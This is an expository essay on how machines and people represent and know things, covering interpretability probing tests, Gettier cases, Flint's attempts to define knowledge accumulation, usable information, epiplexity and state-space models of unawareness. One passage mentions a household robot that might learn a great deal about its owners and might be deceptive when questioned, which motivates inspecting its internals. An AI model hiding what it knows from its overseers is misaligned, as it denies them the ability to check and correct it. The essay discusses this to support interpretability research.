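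This view belongs to a tradition that Siantonas (2023), in *Knowledge and Content*, calls interpretationism, on which the correct assignment of contents is the one that makes most sense of the agent. It has trouble with systems that behave the same way but work differently inside. The lookup table for coin tosses makes the same bets as the bettor with a model of the coin's bias, so an interpreter who watches only the bets must attribute the same beliefs to both. A defender can reply that beliefs belong to the whole agent, and that how its parts are organised is a separate question. That is a fair answer about belief, but it doesn't explain what a particular internal state represents. Siantonas narrows the choice among interpretations by favouring the one on which an agent is best disposed to acquire knowledge. On this principle, someone who could be relying on either a station's timetable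 boards or overheard staff gossip is more likely to be relying on the boards.

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Rodney Brooks argued that perception and movement took far longer to evolve than the reasoning that artificial intelligence usually studied. He therefore thought engineers should build complete creatures from layers, each of which connects sensing to action. His robot Allen had one layer that moved it away from obstacles, another that made it wander and a third that sent it towards distant places. Allen made its way around real rooms without a central model of them. Brooks concluded that representation is the wrong unit for building the bulk of an intelligent system, and that it is better to use the world as its own model.

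Brooks's evidence was the working robots, which show that some sensible behaviour needs no central map, but not that all of it does. University at Buffalo's *Brooks*, a set of notes on the paper, compares his remark that representations exist only "in the eye or mind of the observer" with Dennett's stance. It objects that memory, reasoning and taking advice all require concepts and therefore representations. van Es (2021), in *Tools for Thought*, rejects an exception even for these abilities. He argues that organisms do covary with their surroundings, but that the models describing this covariation are scientists' tools. He also argues that the explanations that work for ordinary perception extend to activities that concern absent things.

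A test between these positions would use something the system can't currently sense. If someone closes a door while a robot with a stored map is in another room, the robot may still set out for the door. Allen would react to the door only when it got there.

### Tests for a network

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these ideas into tests for neural networks. She gives three criteria for saying that a pattern of internal activity h represents a property Z of the input: h carries information about Z, the network uses that information to perform its task, and h could in principle misrepresent Z. She offers these criteria as building blocks that philosophers with different theories can share, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

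To test for information, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts Z from h, and check it on new inputs. If L is the probe's average error in bits (its cross-entropy loss), then

I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − L.

Suppose Z is whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, the two are equally common, and the loss is 0.2 bits. Then the activity carries at least 0.8 bits of information about Z.

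A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. To test that, researchers alter h so that probes become less certain about Z, while leaving information about other properties as it was. If the network uses Z, its output should get worse in the way expected from losing Z. For example, if a network continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time, removing the information about number should bring the two closer to 50% each. A change to 99% "was" and 1% "were" might also make the output worse, but it wouldn't show that the network had been using number.

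The test for error is whether correcting h improves the model's performance. Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects it has treated "waltzes" as a verb. If changing h so that probes read "waltzes" as a noun makes BERT more likely to accept the sentence, then h had misrepresented the word. All of these tests are ideals, since nobody can check every possible probe or hold every other property fixed.

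Some philosophers would drop the criterion of misrepresentation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a test for representation doesn't need it, and also objects that tying representation to one task makes claims about it less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the criterion redundant for belief, where accuracy and use serve similar purposes to Harding's other two criteria. The criterion is still useful in practice to Harding, who wants to explain a network's failures as well as its successes.

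### A thermostat and a stored map

A thermostat's metal strip bends as it cools and closes a contact that turns on the heating below 20 °C. Let h be the position of the contact and Z be whether the room is below 20 °C. If the room is below 20 °C half the time, and the contact is in the right position 95% of the time in either case, then h carries about 0.71 bits about Z. An engineer can test whether the thermostat uses this information by letting coin tosses open and close the contact. The room will then often be too hot or too cold, which shows that the thermostat uses the information. To test for error, the engineer can put a lamp beside the strip when the room is at 17 °C. The strip warms to 24 °C and the heating stays off. Closing the contact by hand then warms the room, which is the improvement that Harding's test requires.

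The thermostat passes, but it also passes if Z is the temperature of the strip, since the contact carries information about that too and could misrepresent it by sticking. On this reading, though, the contact represented the strip's temperature correctly when the lamp was on. The example of the bacteria and the bar magnet has the same ambiguity. The task of heating the room favours the reading about the room, and the thermostat's designers chose that task. By the standard that Shea applies to the plant, a device that responds only to temperature may not represent anything. We also lose very little by saying only that the strip bends and closes a circuit.

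A robot vacuum cleaner might store a floor plan with an entry that marks the kitchen door as open or closed. Its charging dock is 6 metres away through the door and 10 metres away by another route. The robot updates the entry whenever it passes the door, so over many days anyone who reads the entry can predict the door's position better than by guessing. The period has to be long enough for the door to move, because if it never moved, the entropy of its position would be zero and no state could carry information about it.

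Replacing the robot's entry for the door with the result of a coin toss should make the robot choose worse routes on trips where the door matters and not affect its other trips. If it does, the robot uses the entry. Suppose somebody then closes the door while the robot is elsewhere, without the entry being updated. The robot travels 3 metres to the door, turns back and takes the long route, travelling 16 metres in total. It would have travelled 10 metres if an engineer had corrected the entry beforehand.

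The map is a much better candidate for a representation than the thermostat's contact. Its entry for the door stays wrong while the door is out of sight, and the robot combines that entry with others to plan routes from any room. An engineer could describe each memory state and motor command without mentioning doors, but would miss why one wrong entry spoils every route through that place. Shea defends representational explanation on similar grounds, arguing that it captures patterns between internal states and the world that a purely causal description leaves out.

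The criteria are loose enough to count Allen's sonar readings as representations too, since the readings carry information about obstacles, steer the robot and can be wrong. Brooks acknowledged that an observer could find implicit representations in the numbers that pass between his robots' parts, but he thought they were too different from the usual kind to be called representations.

The bettor that stores only d, the number of heads minus the number of tails, is harder to classify. The number carries information about the coin's bias, and the bettor uses it. If a coin with a bias of 1/4 lands heads, so that d = 1, then changing d to −5 will improve the bets, as though d had been wrong about the bias. But d was right about the tosses, and correcting it about the bias makes it wrong about them. Harding allows that in such cases it may be indeterminate which property a state represents. The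 same problem arises for a bettor that stores a belief about the bias, because the probability that b is 3/4 equals 3^d / (3^d + 1), which can be converted back into d. For this one task, the tests give the same results for both bettors.

The same questions arise for brains and artificial networks. A neuroscientist who says that some neurons represent a location, and a researcher who says that part of a network represents the subject of a sentence, both need evidence of information, use and possible error. Research of the second kind belongs to interpretability, the study of what a neural network's internal states represent and how they produce its outputs. Engineers often call any internal activity a "representation", which is a much weaker claim. Interpretability researchers can experiment more easily than neuroscientists because they can read and overwrite every activation. They also know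 what the training rewarded, whereas biologists must reconstruct what selection favoured in frogs. But Harding notes that a language model may go through several kinds of training with different objectives, and that people then give it tasks that none of that training targeted. A researcher who finds a state that tracks grammatical number still has to specify which task the model uses it for.

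## What turns information into knowledge

An agent can represent a fact correctly without knowing it. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner records that the kitchen door is open and leaves to clean another room. While it is away, one person closes the door and another opens it again. The robot's record is correct only because someone happened to reopen the door. Many people would hesitate to say that the robot knows the door is open, so knowledge seems to require more than being right.

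### Justified true belief

In the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers such as Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer defended versions of the view that knowledge is justified true belief. On this view, a person S knows that P if and only if

- P is true;
- S believes that P; and
- S is justified in believing that P.

Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that justified true belief isn't enough for knowledge. In one example, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true, and it is justified because he correctly deduced it from something he had strong evidence for.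 But he doesn't know it, since he based it on the coins in Jones's pocket.

The case works because a person can be justified in believing something false, as Smith was about Jones. Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, turned this into a recipe for attacking almost any definition of knowledge as true belief plus some extra ingredient:

1. Take a belief that has enough of the extra ingredient for knowledge, but is false through bad luck.
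2. Leave the ingredient alone, and add a piece of good luck that makes the belief true.

Suppose Mary can usually recognise her husband across a dim living room. One evening his brother is sitting in her husband's usual chair. She has strong reason to think the brother is in Australia, so she mistakes him for her husband and concludes that her husband is in the living room. Her eyesight is as good as usual. If her husband happens to be in the room, sitting where she can't see him, her belief is true and as well supported as ever, but it isn't knowledge.

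Some philosophers added the condition that no further evidence would undermine the belief. If this covers all possible evidence, no false belief can meet the condition, and Zagzebski thinks it is too strong. If it covers less, the recipe produces counterexamples again. She describes a doctor who diagnoses virus X from a patient's symptoms and very high antibody levels. The symptoms come from an unknown virus and the antibodies from an old infection, but the diagnosis happens to be true because the patient has also just caught virus X, too recently for it to have had any effect.

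*Gettier Cases and Gettier-Style Epistemic Luck* (2015) argues that Zagzebski's recipe is neither necessary nor sufficient for producing Gettier cases. Even if that is right, the definitions of knowledge remain in trouble, because a single successful case is enough to refute one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* reports that no analysis has won wide acceptance and that some philosophers doubt knowledge can be analysed at all. Zagzebski's argument seems to establish that if a standard allows mistakes, someone can meet it and be right by luck.

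### Knowledge without a believer

An engineer who wants to find out what a machine has learned will have difficulty starting from justified true belief, because the engineer may not know which parts of the machine hold beliefs, or whether any do. In the series of posts *The accumulation of knowledge*, Flint (2021) starts from physics instead, and asks what it would mean for knowledge to accumulate in one region of a closed physical system, such as a shipping container full of animals, plants and computers.

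Flint's reasons are practical. In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), the opening post, he gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that unexpectedly learns a great deal about the people it lives with. Its owners might want to switch it off. Questioning a machine won't reveal what it knows if it is trying to be deceptive, so Flint wants a definition that applies directly to the machine's internals. The definition should give necessary and sufficient conditions without taking "agent" or "computer" as a basic concept, but it doesn't have to provide a practical way of measuring anything.

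The simplest account is that knowledge is accumulating in a region if the region increasingly resembles the system as a whole. This works for a ship whose crew is charting a coast on paper, because the lines gradually come to match the shoreline. It fails if the crew stores the chart in a computer, because the charges in the computer's memory don't look like a coast, and an observer who sees a single arrangement of them can't tell what it stands for.

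An observer who could run the same system many times might still discover the code. Flint therefore considers defining the accumulation of knowledge as an increase in mutual information between a region and its surroundings. Suppose a computer with a camera searches for a crate that is equally likely to be in any of eight bays, then stores the bay's number. Over many runs, each bay corresponds to a different pattern in memory, so the mutual information between the memory and the crate's position rises from 0 to 3 bits. To measure this increase, the observer doesn't need to know how the computer represents the bay, or even that the system is a computer.

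But the photons that enter the camera also strike the computer's casing, where they move electrons and break chemical bonds. According to Flint, the casing will end up with high mutual information with the crate's position too, and even a rock orbiting the Earth picks up traces of human affairs from the light that the planet reflects. Mutual information also has trouble accounting for self-knowledge. A computer learns something when it examines its own processor with an electron microscope, but the information an object carries about itself always equals its entropy, I(X; X) = H(X), so by this measure even a rock is a perfect map of itself.

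Flint next tries to exclude such traces by counting only the information in a digital abstraction layer. This is a way of grouping a system's detailed physical states so that anyone who knows which group the system is in now can predict which group it will be in next. In a computer's memory cell, many arrangements of electrons count as "high" and many others as "low". The pattern of highs and lows determines what the computer does next, whatever the individual electrons are doing. In DNA, the groups are the four bases. The marks on the casing aren't part of any such layer, so they no longer count. The computer with the microscope now counts as gaining self-knowledge, because its stored bits come to carry information about its detailed physical state.

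A camera that records everything defeats this definition. Its recordings are digital, and they contain at least as much information about the surroundings as any model that a computer could derive from them. A theorem called the data processing inequality guarantees this. For any function t,

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y),

so computing on X can't increase the information it carries about Y. If the vacuum cleaner replaced a year of video with a compact model of its owners' psychology, its knowledge would, on this definition, stay the same or fall. Flint would be mildly concerned to discover the video and much more concerned to discover the model.

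### Knowledge as commitment

In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), Flint turns from information to action with the example of a computer that is searching for a satellite and can transmit its message only once. At first, the computer has a fair chance of success wherever the satellite is. As it settles on one position, its chance improves if the satellite is there and falls if it is anywhere else. In gaining knowledge, the computer commits to particular states of the world, so Flint proposes measuring knowledge by how much a system's expected performance depends on the state of its environment.

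He describes a test that uses two go-karts. The planning kart looks at the bend ahead and prepares for it. The bumping kart drives straight until it hits a wall, corrects its course slightly and carries on. Just as each kart enters a right-hand bend, an experimenter replaces the bend with a left-hand one. Suppose the planning kart then takes 14 seconds to get round, but would have taken 10 if the bend had been left-hand all along, while the bumping kart takes 20 seconds either way. The swap slows the planning kart by 4 seconds, which shows that it had learned something about the bend, but doesn't slow the bumping kart. Giving the bumping kart a camera that records everything wouldn't change how it drives, so the test avoids the previous counterexample.

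The test has two weaknesses besides the one Flint discusses. It detects commitment but not accuracy, because a kart that had mistaken the right-hand bend for a hairpin would also be committed. It also misses knowledge that applies equally in every environment the experimenter tries. If the planning kart has learned how fast it can corner without skidding, and this speed is the same on every track, no swap will reveal that knowledge.

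Flint's own counterexample is a ship that sinks after its crew has drawn an accurate chart of a coast, but before the chart affects anyone's actions. Anyone who had gone aboard would still have seen knowledge accumulating. One commenter saw no problem and said the ship had merely acquired information that was later lost. Flint replied that he would worry about a vacuum cleaner that was building a model of human psychology even if it never acted on the model.

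In a comment, John Wentworth suggests a way to link knowledge to action without requiring any action to take place. A medieval smith might be able to choose a different treatment for every possible composition of iron, but if he can't tell two compositions apart, he has to treat them the same way. His lack of information therefore limits the plans available to him, and a piece of paper listing the composition of each bar removes that limit. Similarly, the chart allowed the sailors to steer differently for different coastlines, even though they drowned before they could do so. This account handles the ship well, but it depends on what the sailors could have done, and Flint's description of a closed physical system doesn't specify which alternatives to consider. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, argues that people count the chart as knowledge because they expect maps to be legible to others.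 If so, a definition of knowledge would have to take account of possible readers as well as the chart.

### Accessibility relative to a goal

Abram Demski replied to Flint by accepting bare mutual information as the most basic kind of knowledge and building more demanding kinds on top of it. In this broad sense, the computer's casing knows where the crate is. Demski also recognises a basic kind of know-how, the ability to take part successfully in patterns. Even a screw has some, because it fits holes of the right size and goes in further when somebody turns it one way. His idea of accessibility combines information and know-how. Information is accessible relative to a goal if gaining it makes the object better at achieving that goal. An event that slightly rearranges a sleeper's cells may leave information in her body, but if she never notices, that information isn't accessible relative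 to any goal she pursues.

For example, suppose a robot arm's goal is to touch the crate on its first attempt. An arm that chooses a bay at random succeeds one time in eight. If the arm can read the computer's memory, it succeeds every time, but the marks on the casing don't affect how often it succeeds.

Flint agreed that knowledge has a lot to do with usefulness for a goal, but objected that somebody now has to define the goal. This is a serious gap for his project because he hoped to use knowledge to find the agents in a physical system, and he can't do that if he must first work out what each part of the system is trying to achieve. One could count any set of outcomes as a goal and ask how accessible the information is relative to each. That would be precise but too broad, since the casing is excellent at the "goal" of bearing marks that match the crate's position.

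### A record and its key

Another commenter doubted that the casing carries much information about the crate, and gave the example of a one-time pad. Let A be a bit that is 0 if an object is on the left and 1 if it is on the right, and let B be a random key bit. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the two are independent. The record is C = A XOR B, which is 0 if A and B are the same and 1 if they differ.

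| A (location) | B (key) | C (record) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

Someone who reads C = 1 is left with the two middle rows, and the object is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The same happens with C = 0. So H(A | C) = 1 bit, and I(A; C) = 1 − 1 = 0. The key alone also carries no information about A, because it is independent of A. But the key and the record together leave only one row, so

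I(A; B, C) = H(A) − H(A | B, C) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

If the record is in one safe and the key is in another, neither safe contains any information about where the object is, but a region that includes both contains all of it. An observer who measures mutual information one region at a time could therefore miss it. What the record reveals also depends on what its reader already has. Someone who has the key can read the record and learn where the object is, but someone who has only the record can't work out the location, however intelligent they are.

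The marks on the casing resemble C, and the temperature, the lighting and all the earlier marks play the role of B. The marks may reveal the crate's position completely if only that position changes from one run to the next, but they will reveal less if everything else varies unpredictably too. Flint's measure therefore depends on what is allowed to vary between runs. The counterexample probably still holds in a weaker form, because ordinary disorder is unlikely to hide the crate's position as perfectly as a random key would.

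A cipher that is merely hard to break is different. Suppose somebody keeps a log of a million locations, each a fair coin toss between left and right. A one-time pad would need a million random key bits, and the encrypted log would then carry no information about the true one. But people often prefer to use a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from a random one. If the seed has 256 bits, the long string has at most 256 bits of entropy, however random it looks. The encrypted log therefore carries at least

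1,000,000 − 256 = 999,744 bits

of information about the true log. An observer with unlimited computing power could try every seed and cut the possible logs from 2^1,000,000 to at most 2^256. A real observer without the seed can do practically nothing with either encrypted log. Mutual information treats the two very differently because it doesn't take into account how much computing it takes to extract the information.

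### Information that a bounded observer can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that does. They represent an observer by a set V of prediction rules that it is able to use. Each rule f takes a value x of the evidence X, or no evidence at all (written ∅), and returns a probability for each value of the variable Y that the observer wants to predict. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the average error, in bits, of its best rule:

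H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y).

(Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, since there may be rules that get ever closer to the best score without reaching it.) The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that the evidence brings:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues also require that the observer can always ignore the evidence, so usable information is never negative.

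The XOR example shows how much usable information can depend on the choice of V. Suppose an observer has both the key and the record, but can use only logistic regression, which gives each input a weight, adds up the weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. No choice of weights for B and C does better than predicting 1/2 every time. The usable information about A is therefore 0 bits, even though the mutual information is 1 bit. If somebody computes B XOR C and supplies it as a third input, the observer can predict A with a probability as close to 1 as it likes, and the usable information becomes 1 bit.

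Computing can therefore increase usable information, although by the data processing inequality it can't increase mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message. For someone who can read but can't break ciphers, the plain text carries much more usable information than the encrypted text. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this doesn't violate the inequality, because processing the evidence only makes existing information easier to use. Usable information can also differ by direction. Multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from the product is hard, so the primes carry more usable information about the product than the product does about the primes.

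This deals with two of Flint's counterexamples. The marks on the casing carry almost no usable information for an observer without a microscope and enormous computing power. For an observer that can't analyse a year of video in the time available, a model derived from the video can be more informative than the video.

Xu and colleagues prove that this measure can be estimated from samples if V isn't too complex, whereas mutual information is hard to estimate for data with many dimensions. In practice, according to *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021), the estimate requires training only two models, one given the evidence and one not. Probing a neural network's internal activity measures the same kind of quantity, where V is the set of probes the researcher allows.

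Because usable information is an average, it can hide failures in particular cases. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version for single cases, which can be negative. Suppose an observer gives each of eight bays a probability of 1/8, and a misleading photograph then lowers its probability for the right bay to 1/16. The photograph provides log₂(1/16) − log₂(1/8) = −1 bit, and the observer would have done better to ignore it.

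### Structure and noise

Measuring usable information requires choosing a question Y. In the comments on his opening post, Flint raised the broader problem of what distinguishes a random string from a description of the laws of physics. Both might be impossible to compress much, but only the description gives its reader power over the world. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) offers a measure that separates the two and doesn't depend on a particular task.

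They consider all the programs that can assign probabilities to some data X within a time limit T. A program P of length |P| bits, together with a code for the data based on its probabilities, takes an average of

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

bits in total. The best program is the one that makes this total smallest. Its length is the epiplexity of the data, the structure that an observer with that time limit can find. The other term, the time-bounded entropy, is the part that still looks random. A string of coin tosses has a lot of entropy and almost no epiplexity, while a string that simply alternates 0 and 1 has very little of either. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a pseudorandom generator looks almost entirely random to any efficient observer and has almost no epiplexity, although a short program and a short seed produced it.

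They also trained neural networks to predict the behaviour of simple grids. In each grid, a fixed rule updates a row of 64 cells 48 times, setting each cell's next colour based on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The networks quickly learned to predict rule 15, which produces regular patterns. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output they could not distinguish from noise. They improved slowly and continually on rule 54, which had by far the most epiplexity of the three, although all three rules are about equally short.

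These results also suggest that an agent may need a richer ontology because it has less computing power. An observer with enough computing power can predict rule 54 by applying the rule repeatedly, so it needs no other concepts. An observer with less power does better to recognise patterns that move across the grid and learn what happens when they collide. Finzi and colleagues found signs of this in a further experiment. As they allowed more computing, the epiplexity first rose and then suddenly dropped, probably because a network had become able to work through the steps one at a time.

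Finzi and colleagues compared equal amounts of text, chess games and small images. The images contained the most information overall but the least epiplexity, and more than 99% of their information was effectively noise, such as the exact values of pixels. The archive of a camera that records everything could therefore be enormous and still contain only a modest amount of structure for a bounded observer to learn.

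Epiplexity is hard to measure. The two methods that Finzi and colleagues use often rank data in the same order, but one typically gives values several times higher than the other. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that both take too much computation to guide a network's training directly. The structure that a learner finds can also differ from the structure that an observer could find. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) points out that epiplexity describes what is available in principle, regardless of how learning takes place.

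More importantly, epiplexity doesn't depend on whether the structure matches anything in the world. A detailed simulation of an imaginary universe could have high epiplexity, yet a reader would learn nothing from it about the real one. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) instead defines epiplexity as the mutual information between an agent's internal state and the hidden structure of its environment. This is close to Flint's mutual-information definition, except that the designer of a test has to specify beforehand which structure counts.

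### Necessary, sufficient and relative conditions

Knowing any fact that could have been otherwise seems to require some information about the world. If a system's state is independent of where the crate is, the system can be right about the crate only by chance. The XOR example shows that everything the system has access to must be considered together, since each part alone may carry no information. Mathematical facts are different because they couldn't have been otherwise. The product of 384,384 and 20,201 is always 7,764,941,184, so nothing can carry mutual information about it, just as nothing could about a door that never moved. Yet a person who works out the product learns something, and this kind of learning makes sense only for an observer with limited computing power.

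To count as knowledge, information must also be usable by somebody, even if nobody uses it. The ship's chart is a strong reason not to require actual use. The computer's memory shows that resemblance isn't necessary either. A digital layer seems to be a common way to make information easy to retrieve rather than a requirement.

None of these conditions is sufficient alone, and even together they count some lucky correct entries as knowledge. Suppose the computer's memory is right about the crate in 99% of runs. In one run, the camera mistakes an identical-looking decoy in bay 3 for the crate, but the crate happens to be hidden behind the decoy. The entry is correct, the computer can use it, and over all the runs the memory carries plenty of information. This example applies Zagzebski's recipe to a machine. Statistical measures can rule out a system that is usually right by luck, but not luck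 on a particular occasion. This matters little for Flint's purposes, because an owner worried about what a vacuum cleaner could do with its model of human psychology has the same reason to worry if one of the model's predictions is true by luck.

Usefulness depends on a goal, and usability depends on an observer's computing power and on what it already has, such as a key. Once somebody specifies the question and the prediction rules the observer can use, the amount of usable information is a fact rather than a matter of opinion. For the vacuum cleaner, the question might be what its owner will do next, the evidence would be the contents of its memory, and the rules would be those its processor can run in time to act. This replaces the problem of defining the machine's goal with the easier problem of working out what it can compute. Somebody still has to decide where the processor ends and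 the memory begins, though, and Flint had hoped to avoid assuming any such boundary.

The same test applies to the patch robot. An engineer could use its record to locate the ball behind the sofa. The robot itself can use that information only if one of its available computations would answer a question about the ball, and it has no variable for expressing such a question.

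## How an ontology limits what can be known

The patch robot lacks the concept of a ball, which is different from lacking information about one. Logicians and economists have a standard mathematical model of knowledge that handles missing information well but missing concepts badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) traces the model to Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), where knowing something means having information that rules out every possibility in which it is false. Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) states an equivalent idea using only sets. *A Model for Knowledge*, a chapter of a textbook by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, sets out both versions.

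### States an agent can't tell apart

The model starts with a set Ω of possible states of the world. An event is a set of states, such as all the states in which it is raining in London. For each state ω, let P(ω) be the set of states that the agent can't tell apart from ω. These sets are the agent's cells, and they divide up Ω without overlapping. The agent knows an event E if its whole cell lies inside E, so the states in which it knows E are

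K(E) = {ω : P(ω) ⊆ E}.

Suppose a sorting machine receives samples of pure carbon. Each sample is either diamond or graphite, and consists entirely of carbon-12 or entirely of carbon-14, an isotope whose atoms are heavier. There are four states:

Ω = {D12, D14, G12, G14}.

The machine drags each sample across a glass plate. Diamond scratches the glass and graphite doesn't, whichever isotope the sample contains. The machine therefore has two cells, {D12, D14} and {G12, G14}.

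Let the true state be D12. The event "diamond" is {D12, D14}, which contains the machine's whole cell, so the machine knows that the sample is diamond. The event "carbon-12" is {D12, G12}. It is true, but it leaves out D14, which is in the machine's cell, so the machine doesn't know that the sample is carbon-12.

What does the machine know about its own ignorance? Write C for the event "carbon-14", {D14, G14}, and ¬ for "not", which turns an event into the set of all the other states. Neither cell lies inside C, so K(C) is empty and ¬K(C) is the whole of Ω. Every cell lies inside Ω, so

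K(¬K(C)) = K(Ω) = Ω.

The machine knows that it doesn't know that the sample is carbon-14. The same calculation works for carbon-12, so the machine knows that it doesn't know which isotope it has.

In every model with non-overlapping cells, an agent that doesn't know E knows that it doesn't know E. If the agent doesn't know E in some state, its cell there isn't inside E. It has the same cell in every other state of that cell, so it doesn't know E in those states either. The whole cell therefore lies inside ¬K(E). Logicians call this property negative introspection. Hintikka rejected it. He argued that a situation in which an agent has learned more is compatible with what it knows now, but its present situation isn't compatible with what it would know then. If he is right, one situation can be compatible with what the agent knows in another without the reverse being true, so the possibilities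 don't divide into non-overlapping cells.

*What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) describes the notion of knowledge used here as external and based on information. An observer ascribes knowledge to the machine, whether or not the machine reflects on anything. To say that a glass plate and a sensor know their own ignorance therefore means only that nothing in the machine's state settles the isotope, and that this is so in every state compatible with its reading. The cells depend on the machine's sensors, but the observer who built the model chose the four states and the division into isotopes. Hintikka wrote in 1969 that the worlds in question are those we can distinguish in the language we use to describe the agent's attitudes (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Logic*).

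### Uncertainty and unawareness

A chemist in 1800 could tell diamond from graphite, but nobody had the concept of an isotope until the twentieth century. Describing her with the same four states and two cells wrongly implies that she knew she didn't know the isotope, when she had no thoughts about isotopes at all. The machine's operator, who knows what isotopes are but can't measure them, is uncertain, whereas the chemist is unaware, because she lacks the concept she would need to consider the possibility.

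Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, give the example of someone who signs a contract to have a house built and doesn't foresee that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wants. He doesn't know that the regulations will forbid it, but it would be absurd to say that he knows he doesn't know. Economists care about such cases because people can't write contracts about possibilities they haven't thought of.

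One could give the chemist a model with only two states, diamond and graphite. That describes the world as she sees it, but it leaves no way to say that she is missing anything. Several economists instead kept the full set of states and let the agent's possibilities overlap. Dekel and colleagues illustrate the idea with a story about Sherlock Holmes's companion, Watson. A human intruder (state a) makes the dog bark, and a canine intruder (state b) makes the cat howl. If nobody comes (state c), both animals stay quiet. Watson understands a bark or a howl but draws no conclusion from silence, so in state c he still considers all three states possible:

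P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {b}, P(c) = {a, b, c}.

Watson knows {a}, the event that there was a human intruder, only in state a. He knows that he doesn't know {a} only in state b, the only state where all his possibilities lie in {b, c}. In state c he doesn't know {a} and doesn't know that he doesn't know it. If we define being unaware of an event as not knowing it, not knowing that one doesn't know it, and so on at every level, then in state c Watson is unaware of {a} and yet aware of being unaware of {a}. A person might suspect that there is something he has never thought of, but he can hardly have in mind exactly which thing it is.

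### The theorem

Dekel and colleagues prove that no adjustment of this kind will work. They let U(E) be the set of states in which the agent is unaware of E, and don't say how to calculate it. They require only three things:

- An agent that is unaware of E doesn't know E, and doesn't know that it doesn't know E. In symbols, U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)).
- An agent never knows that it is unaware of some particular E, so K(U(E)) is empty.
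- An agent that is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E, so U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).

If the agent also always knows Ω, the event that is true in every state, then U(E) is empty for every E, so the agent is never unaware of anything. Logicians call this assumption necessitation, and it holds automatically in the model with cells.

The proof is short. Suppose that the agent is unaware of E in some state. By the third requirement, it is unaware of U(E) too. By the first requirement, applied to U(E), it doesn't know that it doesn't know U(E). But the second requirement makes "the agent doesn't know U(E)" true in every state, so that event is simply Ω. The agent therefore doesn't know Ω, which contradicts necessitation. In one line,

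U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅.

The chemist example shows what has gone wrong. "She doesn't know that she is unaware of carbon-14" and "the sample is diamond or it isn't" are both true in all four states, so the model represents them by the same set, Ω. In the model she must therefore know both or neither, although the second is obvious to her and she could not know the first.

Giving up necessitation doesn't solve the problem. If we keep a second assumption, monotonicity, an agent that knows E also knows any event that contains E, and an agent that is unaware of anything knows nothing. Dekel and colleagues constructed a three-state model that drops both assumptions, meets the three requirements and leaves an agent unaware of some events while it knows others. But in one state of that model, the agent is aware of an event and doesn't know the most obvious truths about it. Surely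 somebody who is aware of rain knows that if it is raining then it is raining. Dekel and colleagues therefore add the condition that an agent knows such truths about any event it is aware of. This condition is much weaker than necessitation, but under it an agent that is unaware of anything is unaware of everything and again knows nothing.

In *On the state-space model of unawareness*, Rathke (2023) replies that agents who are unaware of something violate necessitation, so nobody can use necessitation to refute the standard model. He proposes a revised version that leaves room for unawareness. This is a good reply to the first result, but the second doesn't use necessitation. Any revision that allows partial unawareness must give up either the weaker condition about obvious truths or one of the three requirements, and all four seem hard to deny of someone who has never conceived of a possibility.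 They are easier to deny of someone who knows what isotopes are but isn't thinking about them, so the theorem may not cover every use of "unaware".

### Spaces with different vocabularies

Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to the combination of two assumptions in standard models. The first is that every statement is either true or false in each state. The second is that whether an agent knows a statement depends only on the set of states in which it is true, so an agent who knows one statement also knows any other that is true in the same states. Later theorists have developed solutions by relaxing one or the other.

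Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, drop the first assumption. They replace the single set of states with several, some described in richer vocabularies than others. The carbon example needs four:

- {D12, D14, G12, G14}, for agents that have both concepts;
- {D, G}, for agents that have only the concepts of diamond and graphite;
- {12, 14}, for agents that have only the concepts of the isotopes; and
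- a set with one blank state, for agents that have neither.

Each state in a richer space reduces to a state in every poorer one when we delete whatever the poorer vocabulary can't express. D12 and D14 both reduce to D in the second space. An event now consists of some states in one space together with all the richer states that reduce to them. "Diamond" is {D, D12, D14}. "Carbon-14" is {14, D14, G14}, and its negation is {12, D12, G12}. D and G belong to neither, because in those states it is neither true nor false that the sample is carbon-14.

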